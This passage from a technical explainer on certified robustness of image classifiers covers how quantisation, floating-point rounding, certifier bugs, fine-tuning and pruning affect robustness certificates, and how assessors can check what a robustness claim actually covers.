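This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The factor comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, where 1.96 is the point on the bell curve for the 5% level and 0.84 is the point for the 80% chance. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain.

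| Standard deviation between seeds | Difference to detect | Seeds per method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 1 point | 3 |
| 0.4 points | 0.4 points | 16 |
| 0.4 points | 0.2 points | 64 |
| 11.8 points | 5 points | 90 |
| 28.9 points | 5 points | 535 |

When the calculated number of seeds is small, it is wise to add one or two more, because the standard deviation also has to be estimated from those runs.

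Repeating the training with more seeds takes a long time mainly because each network must also be certified. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train an MTL-IBP network and 75 hours to certify it. Training and certifying a SABR network took about 51 hours in total. Over three seeds, the two methods' average certified accuracies differed by 0.38 points, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.42. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 20 seeds per method, or 113 days on a single graphics processor.

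## Converting, deploying and updating a certified network

A verifier usually analyses a network's weights as they are at the end of training. Before deploying the network in a phone or car, developers often convert it to a number format with fewer bits or move it to other hardware. Later they may prune it or train it further. Each of these steps can change the network's outputs, and the certificate covers only the version that the verifier analysed.

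### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces a network's weights and neuron values with small integers, often of 8 bits, to save memory and power. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, model the scheme used in PyTorch, a popular programming library for neural networks:

integer = round(value / s + z)

Here s is the step size and z is the integer that stands for zero. With s = 0.02 and z = 128, the value 0.317 becomes 144, which stands for 0.32. An 8-bit integer can't exceed 255, so every value above 2.54 becomes 2.54.

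A small example in Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, shows how such rounding can break a property. The network computes

ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

and its output must be at least 2.7. For the input (0.749, 0.498), exact arithmetic gives 2.745. With six binary digits after the point, the output is about 2.69, which violates the requirement. The direction of rounding matters here. Six binary digits allow only multiples of 1/64, and cutting both inputs down to the next lower multiple gives 2.69, while rounding them to the nearest multiple gives 2.75. Two devices with the same word length could therefore disagree about the property.

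Sena and colleagues also verified two small networks at every word length up to 32 bits. One identifies species of iris from four measurements, and the other recognises vowels in pictures of 5 × 5 pixels. Each property requires the answer to stay the same throughout a box of inputs. For the irises, the size of the box is a percentage of each measurement's full range. Some verdicts changed several times:

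| Property | Proved at | Counterexample found at |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, 40% box | 6, 8 and 12–32 bits | 7 and 9–11 bits |
| Iris versicolor, 50% box | 6 bits | 7–32 bits |
| Iris setosa, 50% box | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8–31 bits |
| Letter A, box with side 20 | 7–13 bits | 14–32 bits, apart from two time-outs |

At 6 bits, the verifier proved every iris property. The format uses all 6 bits for the sign and the whole-number part, so it cannot represent fractions, although the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The network probably passes because it can hardly react to its inputs. Most verdicts stop changing at around 12 bits for the irises and 14 for the vowels, but the one for Iris setosa changes again between 31 and 32 bits. A proof at one word length therefore does not guarantee the property at another, even a longer one.

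Verification results also depend on how the verifier models the device. Sena and colleagues replaced the curved activation functions with lookup tables. When they refined the table from one decimal place to two, a counterexample for one vowel property disappeared. Huang and colleagues point out that earlier verifiers for quantised networks supported only simplified schemes, which differ from what PyTorch computes. A proof about a simplified scheme may therefore not hold for the deployed network.

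Huang and colleagues verified quantised MNIST networks on 100 test pictures, allowing up to 30 minutes for each. The radii appear to be in brightness steps out of 255. Each cell gives the percentage of pictures proved robust, followed by the percentage left undecided.

| Network | Accuracy | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 12 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 | 97.72% | 96 / 0 | 89 / 0 | 62 / 8 | 33 / 8 |
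| Two hidden layers of 512 | 98.33% | 88 / 11 | 16 / 82 | 1 / 92 | 0 / 78 |
| Small convolutional network | 95.36% | 90 / 0 | 64 / 1 | 31 / 3 | 11 / 0 |

The largest network has the highest accuracy and the fewest proofs of robustness, but most of its pictures are undecided, so it may or may not be less robust than the others.

Huang and colleagues compared four of their networks before and after quantisation. They counted a picture as resisting attack if the verifier either proved it robust or could not decide. By this measure, the original networks did better than the quantised ones below a certain radius and worse above it.

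The advantage at large radii may not be real. Quantisation widened the gap between the number of pictures that resisted attack and the number proved robust, so more of the quantised networks' apparent successes were undecided. Quantised networks are also harder to attack, because PGD follows the slope of the loss, and a rounded value stays constant between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues' attack instead uses the slope of the unrounded value, which is only an approximation, so it may have missed adversarial examples for some of the undecided pictures.

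### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers round even when nobody quantises the network. Single precision, the usual format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, and double precision keeps 53. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 digits, so single precision rounds it back to 2²⁴:

single precision: (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

double precision: (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 1

The order of operations can also change the result. In single precision, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and different processors and libraries may add them in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

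Most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined whether this assumption can make a Lipschitz certificate false. A Lipschitz bound usually overestimates how fast the scores can change, and the overestimate might have been large enough to cover rounding errors. Murray tested a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness, while the networks ran in single precision.

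Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. An attack on the certified test pictures at the usual radii found none. The attack could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny and most pictures pass certification by a comfortable margin.

Someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. In single precision, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes much of the useful signal. Accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of those, the attack found another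 picture within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes led to 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. Someone who buys a network from an untrusted supplier therefore can't rely on a certifier that ignores rounding.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Two inputs can be as close together as the number format allows and still round to different values, so the score can jump by a fixed amount over almost no distance. Murray instead keeps the constant L for exact arithmetic and subtracts separate allowances for rounding:

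margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin itself. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original picture, and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball. The proof uses E₁ to get from the computed margin to the exact one at the original picture, L to bound the exact margin at any other point in the ball, and E₂ to get back to the computed margin at that point. The certifier also checks that no number becomes too large for the format.

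Fewer pictures pass with the extra allowances. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters. The allowances in the last column are smaller because a second run in double precision measures the rounding error at each picture and the size of the neuron values.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Exact arithmetic assumed | Sound for single precision | With measurements |
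|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The CIFAR-10 network loses 19 points and the 62-class EMNIST network loses less than one, although they have the same architecture. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers, and CIFAR-10 images have a larger norm, on average about 207 times the perturbation radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 is slightly larger than the allowance for the perturbation.

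Wider networks also lose more certified inputs. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the drop in the certified share rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. Measurements recovered about four fifths of that loss.

The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation that takes between 5 seconds and about 3 minutes per network. In double precision, making the check sound lost no certificates. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing, because its error bounds become useless when a neuron's number of inputs approaches 2ᵖ, where p is the number of significant bits. A 16-bit format with 11 significant bits has a limit of 2,048 inputs, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. Many accelerators multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in single precision, which reduces the error. Murray leaves this case to future work.

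Bound propagation can lose even more. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly, a verifier that passes linear bounds through the network and can account for rounding. On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00% when it accounted for single-precision rounding errors, even though the test undercounted them. The drop was this large because GPUPoly adds a rounding term to every product, and these terms compound through the layers. The two methods' figures aren't directly comparable, because GPUPoly certified a smaller set of perturbations.

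Murray's theorem holds for any order of addition, which is one important way that machines differ. It assumes that very small numbers keep their value, but the TensorFlow library sets them to zero in single precision. Murray therefore ran the networks in a separate program and extended the theory on paper to cover TensorFlow's convention. The theory still does not cover operations that a chip fuses into one step.

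Murray describes work by Szász and colleagues, who deliberately used these differences to build networks with a hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular order of addition or a particular precision. Anyone who certifies such a network on one machine and deploys it on another could miss the behaviour.

### Faults in the certifier

Programming errors in a certifier can produce false certificates. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable faults in the reference program for GloRo, a method for training and certifying Lipschitz-bounded networks. In one demonstration, the program certified a network as robust on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at ε = 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

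Brau and colleagues also warn about a weakness in the power method, a common way of calculating Lipschitz constants. The method applies a layer to a vector repeatedly, which turns the vector towards the direction the layer stretches most. Its estimates approach the true constant from below, so stopping early can give a value that is too small. Suppose a layer leaves one of its two inputs unchanged and shrinks the other by 10%, so that its constant is 1. If the method starts halfway between these two directions, its first estimate is 0.95. For ten such layers in a row, using the first estimate for each gives a product of 0.61 instead of 1, which makes every certified radius 65% too large.

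Gram iteration approaches the constant from above, so stopping early makes the radii too small but never unsound. For the same layer, its successive estimates are 1.35, 1.13 and 1.05. Tobler and colleagues ran it with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray ran the main calculation in double precision and added a proven limit on the rounding error, which took 19.5 seconds. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theorems, but the Python program that applies them is unverified.

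### When a certificate survives a change of weights

Fine-tuning, which is further training from the existing weights, changes the function itself. An old certificate can still apply if the change is small enough. Suppose that no score moves by more than τ anywhere in the ball. The correct class can lose at most τ and a competitor can gain at most τ, so

new margin ≥ (correct score − τ) − (competing score + τ) = old margin − 2τ

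This requires a lower limit on the old margin throughout the ball. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, use the same quantity to define robustness, requiring the smallest lead over any wrong class anywhere in the ball to be positive. If a verifier has proved that this lead is at least 0.4, the certificate still holds after a change with τ = 0.15, because at least 0.1 remains. With τ = 0.25, the lower limit falls to −0.1 and the certificate no longer holds. The updated network may still be robust, but someone has to verify it again.

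A developer who plans to update a network should save the proven margin for each picture, because a verdict of "robust" alone doesn't show how much the network can change before the certificate becomes invalid.

Comparing the two networks on the test pictures is not enough to find τ. In the small network B from the hand calculation, both hidden neurons have weights (1, 0), and the proven margin around the input (0.5, 0) is 0.4 at ε = 0.3. If fine-tuning changes both neurons' weights to (1, t), the output changes by 2t·x₂. At the original input x₂ is zero, so the two networks agree for any t, but at the edge of the ball they differ by up to 0.6t. Because the output is already a margin, this difference doesn't need to be doubled, and the certificate still holds as long as 0.6t is below 0.4, or t is below about 0.67.

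Limits calculated from the weights alone are valid but often far too large. If fine-tuning changes each of a neuron's 784 weights by up to 0.001 and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the neuron's sum can change by up to 0.784. In practice most of these changes cancel, but a proof must cover the worst case. Differential verification gets tighter limits by tracking the difference between the original and modified networks layer by layer. Murray notes that the existing methods assume exact arithmetic for both networks.

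The same rule also lets a verifier analyse a smaller, pruned network and transfer the result to the original, if it can bound the difference between them. Li and colleagues' solver runs on special hardware with few variables, so they need to shrink the verification problem, and certificate transfer for pruned networks is one of their methods.

Lipschitz-bounded networks are the easiest to update. If fine-tuning keeps every layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, the old radius formula still holds, and one forward pass per image gives the new certificates. Retraining an ordinary network from new random weights can change its scores by any amount, so the transfer rule is of little use in that case.

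### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole neurons. It can make a network less robust and yet easier to certify, as network A shows:

| Network | Hidden weights | Answer really changes at | IBP proves every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| A with one weight pruned | (1, 0) and (1, −1) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A with both weights pruned | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

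Pruning one weight makes the network less robust, because nothing cancels the remaining weight on x₂ anymore. But the IBP radius rises from 0.25 to 0.33, since the IBP bound never reflected the cancellation. Pruning both weights turns A into B, which restores the original robustness and makes all of it provable.

In larger networks, pruning can also reduce the number of unstable neurons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* with branch-and-bound verification. On CIFAR-10, appropriate pruning raised certified accuracy by up to 8.2% after standard training and up to 24.5% after adversarial training. They attribute the gains to tighter bounds and fewer splits. Their own pruning method, designed to reduce instability, worked better than existing ones.

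Those best cases come from networks that were not trained to be certifiable. Certified training already reduces the number of unstable neurons, so pruning has less to improve. A higher certified accuracy after pruning may also reflect easier verification, as in the second row of the table, so the developer should check adversarial accuracy as well.

### Reusing earlier proofs

When the transfer rule fails, the developer has to run the verifier again, but it can reuse the splits from the earlier run. The splits in branch-and-bound form a tree whose leaves are the cases the verifier settled. After a small update, roughly the same splits are likely to work.

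*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that saves the tree of case splits from verifying the original network and starts the new verification at that tree's leaves. It calculates bounds for every leaf with the new weights, and splits further where those bounds are too loose. The leaves still cover every combination of neuron states, so the new proof is as sound as one from scratch.

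Starting at the leaves saves less than one might expect. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 branching points, so skipping those saves about half of the calculations, or a speed-up of at most about two. IVAN gains more by also removing splits that did little to tighten the bounds and by favouring neurons whose splits worked well before. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and 3.8 times as fast on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. (These are geometric means.)

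Proof sharing reuses part of a proof for a different question. It is most useful when one picture leads to very many similar questions. For example, if an attacker may change any three pixels of an MNIST picture, there are about 80 million choices of pixels. The verifier first finds a template, which is a box of neuron values in a middle layer from which the remaining layers always produce the right answer. For each new question, the verifier calculates bounds only up to that layer. If the bounds fit inside the template, the proof is complete.

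Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, give a formula for the benefit. In simplified form, for a network with L layers and a template after layer k,

time with sharing / time without = 1 + overhead − ρ × (L − k)/L

where ρ is the share of questions that fit the template. Take a network with seven layers, a template after the second and an overhead of 10%. If 80% of the questions fit, verification is about 1.9 times as fast. If none fit, it takes 10% longer.

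Das and colleagues tested an existing method that always places templates after the second and third layers. They used 750,000 questions per network, drawn from ten pictures. On an MNIST network with certified training against patches, 87.0% of the questions fitted a template and verification was 1.91 times as fast. On a PGD-trained MNIST network, only 0.5% fitted and verification took about 10% longer.

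The main reason is again unstable neurons. A template has to contain the bounds for every question it covers, so any neuron that is unstable for one question is unstable in the template too. If different questions make different neurons unstable, a template covering them all becomes too loose to prove anything. Training affects how often this happens. When Das and colleagues compared six training methods on an architecture with seven layers of 200 neurons, fewer questions generally fitted the templates after standard or PGD training than after certified training.

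The program FastCert tests a sample of 200 queries per image, then chooses which layers to use for templates and how many templates to create, or uses none. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed method on average. On the PGD-trained MNIST network, it chose better layers and turned the fixed method's slowdown into a 1.17-times speed-up. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, no templates worked, and FastCert limited the slowdown to about 1%.

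Das and colleagues share proofs between questions about one network, so their figures don't show how much an update would save. How much of a proof remains valid after an update depends on which layers changed. A template is a statement about the layers after it, so it still holds if fine-tuning changes only earlier layers, and the verifier only has to check whether the new bounds fit inside it. If fine-tuning changes only later layers, the template needs a new proof, but the bounds up to the template remain valid. When all the layers change, both the template and the bounds must be checked before they can be reused.

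### Certificates for many networks at once

A verifier can also treat the weights as ranges, as it does the pixels, so that one certificate covers every network whose weights lie within those ranges. Suppose the two hidden neurons in the small example have weights (1, t₁) and (1, t₂), where t₁ and t₂ can each be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. The output is 2x₁ + (t₁ + t₂)x₂. At ε = 0.3, its lowest possible value is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so all of these networks are robust. If the range is −0.7 to 0.7, the lowest value is −0.02, and the joint certificate fails even though most of the networks are still robust.

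Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single set. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, they certified boxes of weights and added up the probability in those boxes, which gives a lower limit on the probability that a randomly drawn network is robust. They did this for networks with millions of parameters, on tasks that included MNIST and aircraft collision avoidance.

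The drawback is that the boxes have to be wide. If a million weights follow independent normal distributions, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of each weight's mean contains practically none of the networks, because nearly every network has at least one weight outside it. A box that extends five standard deviations contains about 56% of them. The bounds must then hold even if all the weights take their worst values in the box at once, which is practically impossible under the distribution.

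In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) bound every weight update that a limited change to the training data could cause. After the last step, they have a box containing every set of weights that training could have produced, and they can certify the whole box. The uncertainty from each step carries into the next, so the box tends to widen as training goes on.

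*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this growth by dividing the training pictures into separate groups, training one network on each group, and letting the networks vote. Adding or removing one picture affects only one group and therefore only one vote. By the same argument as in the transfer rule, changing a vote reduces the winner's lead by at most two, so a lead of more than 2n votes survives n added or removed pictures. The method guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test pictures against more than 500 added training pictures on MNIST and against nine on CIFAR-10.

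The vote needs a lead of more than 1,000 to withstand 500 changes, so it needs more than 1,000 networks. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, which leaves fewer than 60 for each network. A network can learn simple digits from so few pictures, but not photographs, which helps explain the much weaker result on CIFAR-10. The guarantee also applies only when the test picture is unperturbed. Covering changes to the training data and the test picture at the same time would require a further proof for the voting networks.

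## Checking what a robustness claim covers

A claim that a classifier is "certifiably robust" can be about one image, a share of the images it will be given, or every network that a training recipe produces. An assessor has to find out which is meant, because evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

### Three claims and their evidence

A picture claim is that one trained network gives the same answer for every change of up to ε to one input. The evidence for it is a proof, so if the verifier is sound and analysed the right file, testing more pictures or training more networks adds no further evidence. A single adversarial example within ε would refute the claim.

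A test-set claim is about one trained network and a population of inputs, such as the photographs of road signs that a car's camera will take. The claim is a statistical estimate based on the verifier's proofs. It needs a large enough random sample from that population, and the developer must not have used the same pictures for tuning. If the certified accuracy is 62%, someone still has to run the verifier on the next picture to find out whether it is among the 62%.

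A claim about a training recipe applies to networks that nobody has trained yet. The evidence for it comes from networks trained with different seeds and certified on the same images, so the sample size is the number of networks.

Claims about an architecture are broader still, because they would have to hold for every training recipe. CNN7's certified accuracy, for example, depends so heavily on the training method that no single figure describes the architecture.

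### One network, several numbers

The verifier also affects certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues certified their published MTL-IBP networks with IBP alone, with the better of IBP and CROWN, and with branch-and-bound for the images that these fast methods could not settle. Each row of the table gives one network's certified accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | Better of IBP and CROWN | With branch-and-bound |
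|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.67 | 97.17 | 98.38 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.45 | 92.45 | 93.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00 | 51.35 | 63.24 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64 | 34.64 | 35.44 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.11 | 23.65 | 26.09 |

With the same weights, the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 0%, 51% or 63%, depending on the verifier. For the 8/255 network, the choice of verifier changes certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most of this contrast is probably due to the coefficient of the IBP loss in training, which was 0.004 for the first network and 0.5 for the second.

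All the figures in a row are lower bounds on the same true robust accuracy, so the highest is the most informative. A low figure from a fast verifier is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks robustness.

Branch-and-bound can take an extremely long time, so users set a time limit for each image. If the verifier reaches the limit, the result is "unknown", and the image does not count towards certified accuracy. With a longer limit, the verifier can prove robustness for some of these images, which raises certified accuracy, and find adversarial examples for others, which lowers the upper bound on true robust accuracy.

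When Kaulen and colleagues cut the verification time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds, most of the networks on their Pareto fronts stayed there. The total verification time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of 6.3. On Tiny ImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds, and MTL-IBP's verification time fell only from 208 to 119 hours.

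The hours also show roughly how many pictures the shorter limit affected. The CIFAR-10 total covers ten networks with 10,000 pictures each, so the average time per picture fell from 47.2 to 7.5 seconds. A picture that reaches the new limit takes 100 seconds, so at most 7.5% of the pictures can have reached it. The shorter limit saves at most 900 seconds on each of those pictures, so at least 4.4% must have reached it to account for the drop in the average. Losing a few points of certified accuracy may be acceptable when a developer is choosing among candidate networks, but Kaulen and colleagues recommend long limits for final results.

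A stated time limit doesn't fully describe how much computation went into a check. De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800 seconds per picture, but on most datasets their program could stop much earlier if a time-out seemed likely. A faster processor also settles more cases in the same time. Le and Cao took their five-minute limit from the verification competition, but had no access to the competition's graphics processor. They used a quarter of a newer one with a similar theoretical speed, so the limits are only roughly comparable.

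A single paper can report different figures for the same network. De Palma and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 93.58% on MNIST at 0.3 for a network trained with CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP, but their comparison of verifiers lists 93.46% for the same network. The difference of 12 pictures could come from another verification run or a typing error. A list of verdicts for each picture would settle it.

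### Counting the unknowns

Suppose that a developer trains a road-sign classifier and runs a verifier on 2,000 test pictures at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255:

| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| Correct and proved robust | 1,240 |
| Correct, but the verifier found an adversarial example | 320 |
| Correct, but unknown at the time limit | 80 |
| Misclassified | 360 |

The certified accuracy is 1,240/2,000, or 62.0%. Some or all of the 80 unknown pictures may be robust, so the true robust accuracy on this test set lies between 62.0% and 66.0%. Other ways of counting make the network look better:

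- Counting the unknown pictures as robust gives 1,320/2,000, or 66.0%.
- Leaving out the unknown pictures gives 1,240/1,920, or 64.6%.
- Leaving out the misclassified pictures gives 1,240/1,640, or 75.6%.
- Leaving out both groups gives 1,240/1,560, or 79.5%.

Each percentage measures something different, but a developer could call any of them the share of pictures "verified", so an assessor should ask for the four counts.

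### A stable answer can be wrong

A prediction can be certified as robust and still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only correctly classified pictures. In use, the pictures have no labels, so a certificate doesn't show whether the prediction is correct.

Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, tested whether a certificate is evidence that the answer is correct. They trained small networks on ten classes of German traffic signs and certified up to 4,800 test pictures at many radii. In their numerical example, accepting only answers certified at a small radius reduced correct answers from about 90% to 80% of all pictures, and wrong ones from about 8% to 2%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong therefore fell from about one in 12 to one in 41. Misclassified pictures evidently tend to lose their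 certificates at smaller radii than correctly classified ones, but some wrong answers are still certified.

Randomly rotating or scaling the pictures made the certificates less useful for telling correct classifications from mistakes. On the original pictures, the PGD-trained network had a larger certified radius for a randomly chosen correctly classified picture than for a randomly chosen misclassified one about 88% of the time. This figure fell to 77% with rotations of up to 30 degrees and to 54% with scaling, close to the 50% expected by chance. The network's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 71.9% with rotation and 38.6% with scaling, so the certificates were least informative on the set of pictures with the most mistakes.

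Certificates can become easier to obtain very far from the training data. Network B from the hand calculation changes its answer only at x₁ = 0, so at the input (500, 0) a verifier can prove robustness for every radius below 500, compared with 0.5 at the original input. This holds even if the training data contained nothing like that input.

Franco and colleagues proved a general version of this for ReLU networks. A straight path away from the origin eventually stays in one region where the network is linear, and there the leading class's advantage normally keeps growing with distance. If the perturbation ball also fits inside that region, the network is robust there. They note that this is unlikely for images, because pixel values are limited to between 0 and 1.

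Unrelated pictures within that range can still get certificates. Franco and colleagues trained another network on all 43 classes of traffic signs, adding pictures of other things to teach it to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They compared the certified radii of traffic signs with those of photographs from CIFAR-10. In about 81% of random pairs of one sign and one photograph, the photograph had the larger radius. A simple detector based on the network's confidence ranked the traffic sign higher in about 98% of pairs.

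The researchers see this experiment as confirming their theorem, but the theorem concerns inputs at extreme distances. With three other training methods, the traffic sign had the larger radius in 55% to 60% of pairs, so the reversal was probably due more to how that one network was trained. But with all four training methods, a certificate was a poor way to tell whether a picture showed a traffic sign. A deployed system that relies on certificates needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, which Franco and colleagues also recommend.

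### What the ISO standard requires

According to the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023), a formal analysis of robustness can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, and a guarantee around one test input does not extend to other inputs.

Developers must use clear attributes to define the domain, which is the set of inputs the network is meant to handle. For a face detector, these could include a minimum size of 40 × 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face being visible. When developers claim stability, they must state the domain, the possible outputs and the property they expect to hold.

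The standard's stability criterion applies to a whole domain, not just a set of examples. A perturbation ball around one picture can be such a domain, so a robustness claim about a single picture fits this definition. A certified accuracy of 62% doesn't establish stability for "road signs" as a domain, since it comes from a sample of pictures and leaves 38% of those pictures without a proof. The standard gives aircraft collision avoidance as a case where guarantees for all valid inputs are practical, because each input has a meaning and a known range. Defining all valid pictures of a road sign in terms of pixels is much harder.

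A developer comparing two networks must use the same task, domain and objective. These conditions rule out comparing certified accuracies at different radii, but they allow the verifier and its time limit to differ. The two figures for De Palma and colleagues' network, 51.35% and 63.24%, meet all three conditions but differ even though they come from the same weights.

The standard has separate clauses on deployment and on changes in robustness during operation. A draft of its third part, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, covers statistical methods, which are needed to support test-set and recipe claims. The draft's headings include continuous validation and re-evaluation.

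### A certification record

An assessor can check a claim only if the developer has recorded what the verifier analysed and how. This is a possible record for the invented road-sign classifier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | signs-v3.onnx, SHA-256 hash 7c1e…94af |
| Architecture and recipe | CNN7 with MTL-IBP; settings file with hash 02bd…e6f1 |
| Preprocessing | Resize to 32 × 32 pixels, divide by 255, subtract 0.5, divide by 0.25 |
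| Number format | Single precision, with exact arithmetic assumed by the verifier; the car uses an unverified 8-bit conversion |
| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, ε = 2/255, on the scale from 0 to 1 before normalisation |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, code version 5d20c8e, default settings |
| Time limit and hardware | 300 seconds per picture on one H100 processor |
| Inputs | 2,000 randomly chosen road signs from daytime recordings in Germany, one picture each; list of files and verdicts attached |
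| Results | 1,240 proved, 320 with adversarial examples, 80 unknown, 360 misclassified |
| Tuning data | 5,000 pictures of other signs |
| Seeds | 1 to 5; this network has seed 3, chosen for its certified accuracy on the tuning pictures |
| Certified accuracy of the other four networks | 58.9%, 60.3%, 60.8% and 61.5% on the same 2,000 test pictures |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an assessor can compare hashes to confirm that a file is the one the verifier analysed. The hash does not cover preprocessing done outside the file, so that preprocessing needs its own entry.

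The scale of ε is easy to get wrong. The preprocessing here ends with a division by 0.25, which makes every change four times as large. If the developer had applied a radius of 2/255 after that step, the certificate would cover changes of only half a brightness step, instead of two, in the original picture.

Kaulen and colleagues' paper is a useful example of how to fill in the technical entries. It lists the processors and memory, software versions, verifier settings and time limits for each experiment.

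### Judging three sentences

The developer of the road-sign classifier might make claims about a picture, a test set and a training recipe. An assessor can compare each claim with the record.

Suppose a developer claims, "The classifier in our car gives the same answer for picture 417 under any change of up to 2/255," and the attached list shows a proof for that picture. The proof applies to signs-v3.onnx, but the car runs an 8-bit conversion that nobody has verified. The claim also omits the norm. The record supports a narrower statement: "In exact arithmetic, signs-v3.onnx classifies picture 417 correctly and keeps that answer for every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255." To make the claim about the car, the developer has to verify the 8-bit version or prove that the conversion changes the scores too little to change the answer.

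The claim "Our classifier is certifiably robust on 75.6% of road signs" leaves out the 360 misclassified pictures. With all 2,000 pictures included, certified accuracy is 62.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59.9% to 64.1%. The developer chose the network using other pictures, so the selection did not inflate this estimate. But the sample contains only daytime pictures from Germany, and the claim should include that limit. A claim about night driving or another country would need a new sample. The estimate applies only to signs-v3.onnx, not to the version in the car.

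*"Our recipe produces networks with 62% certified accuracy."* The 62% belongs to one network, which the developer selected from five. The five average 60.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the recipe's average on these pictures is about 59.2% to 62.2%. Someone who repeats the training with a new seed should expect about 60.7%, and has to run the verifier on the new network before claiming that it is robust on particular pictures.
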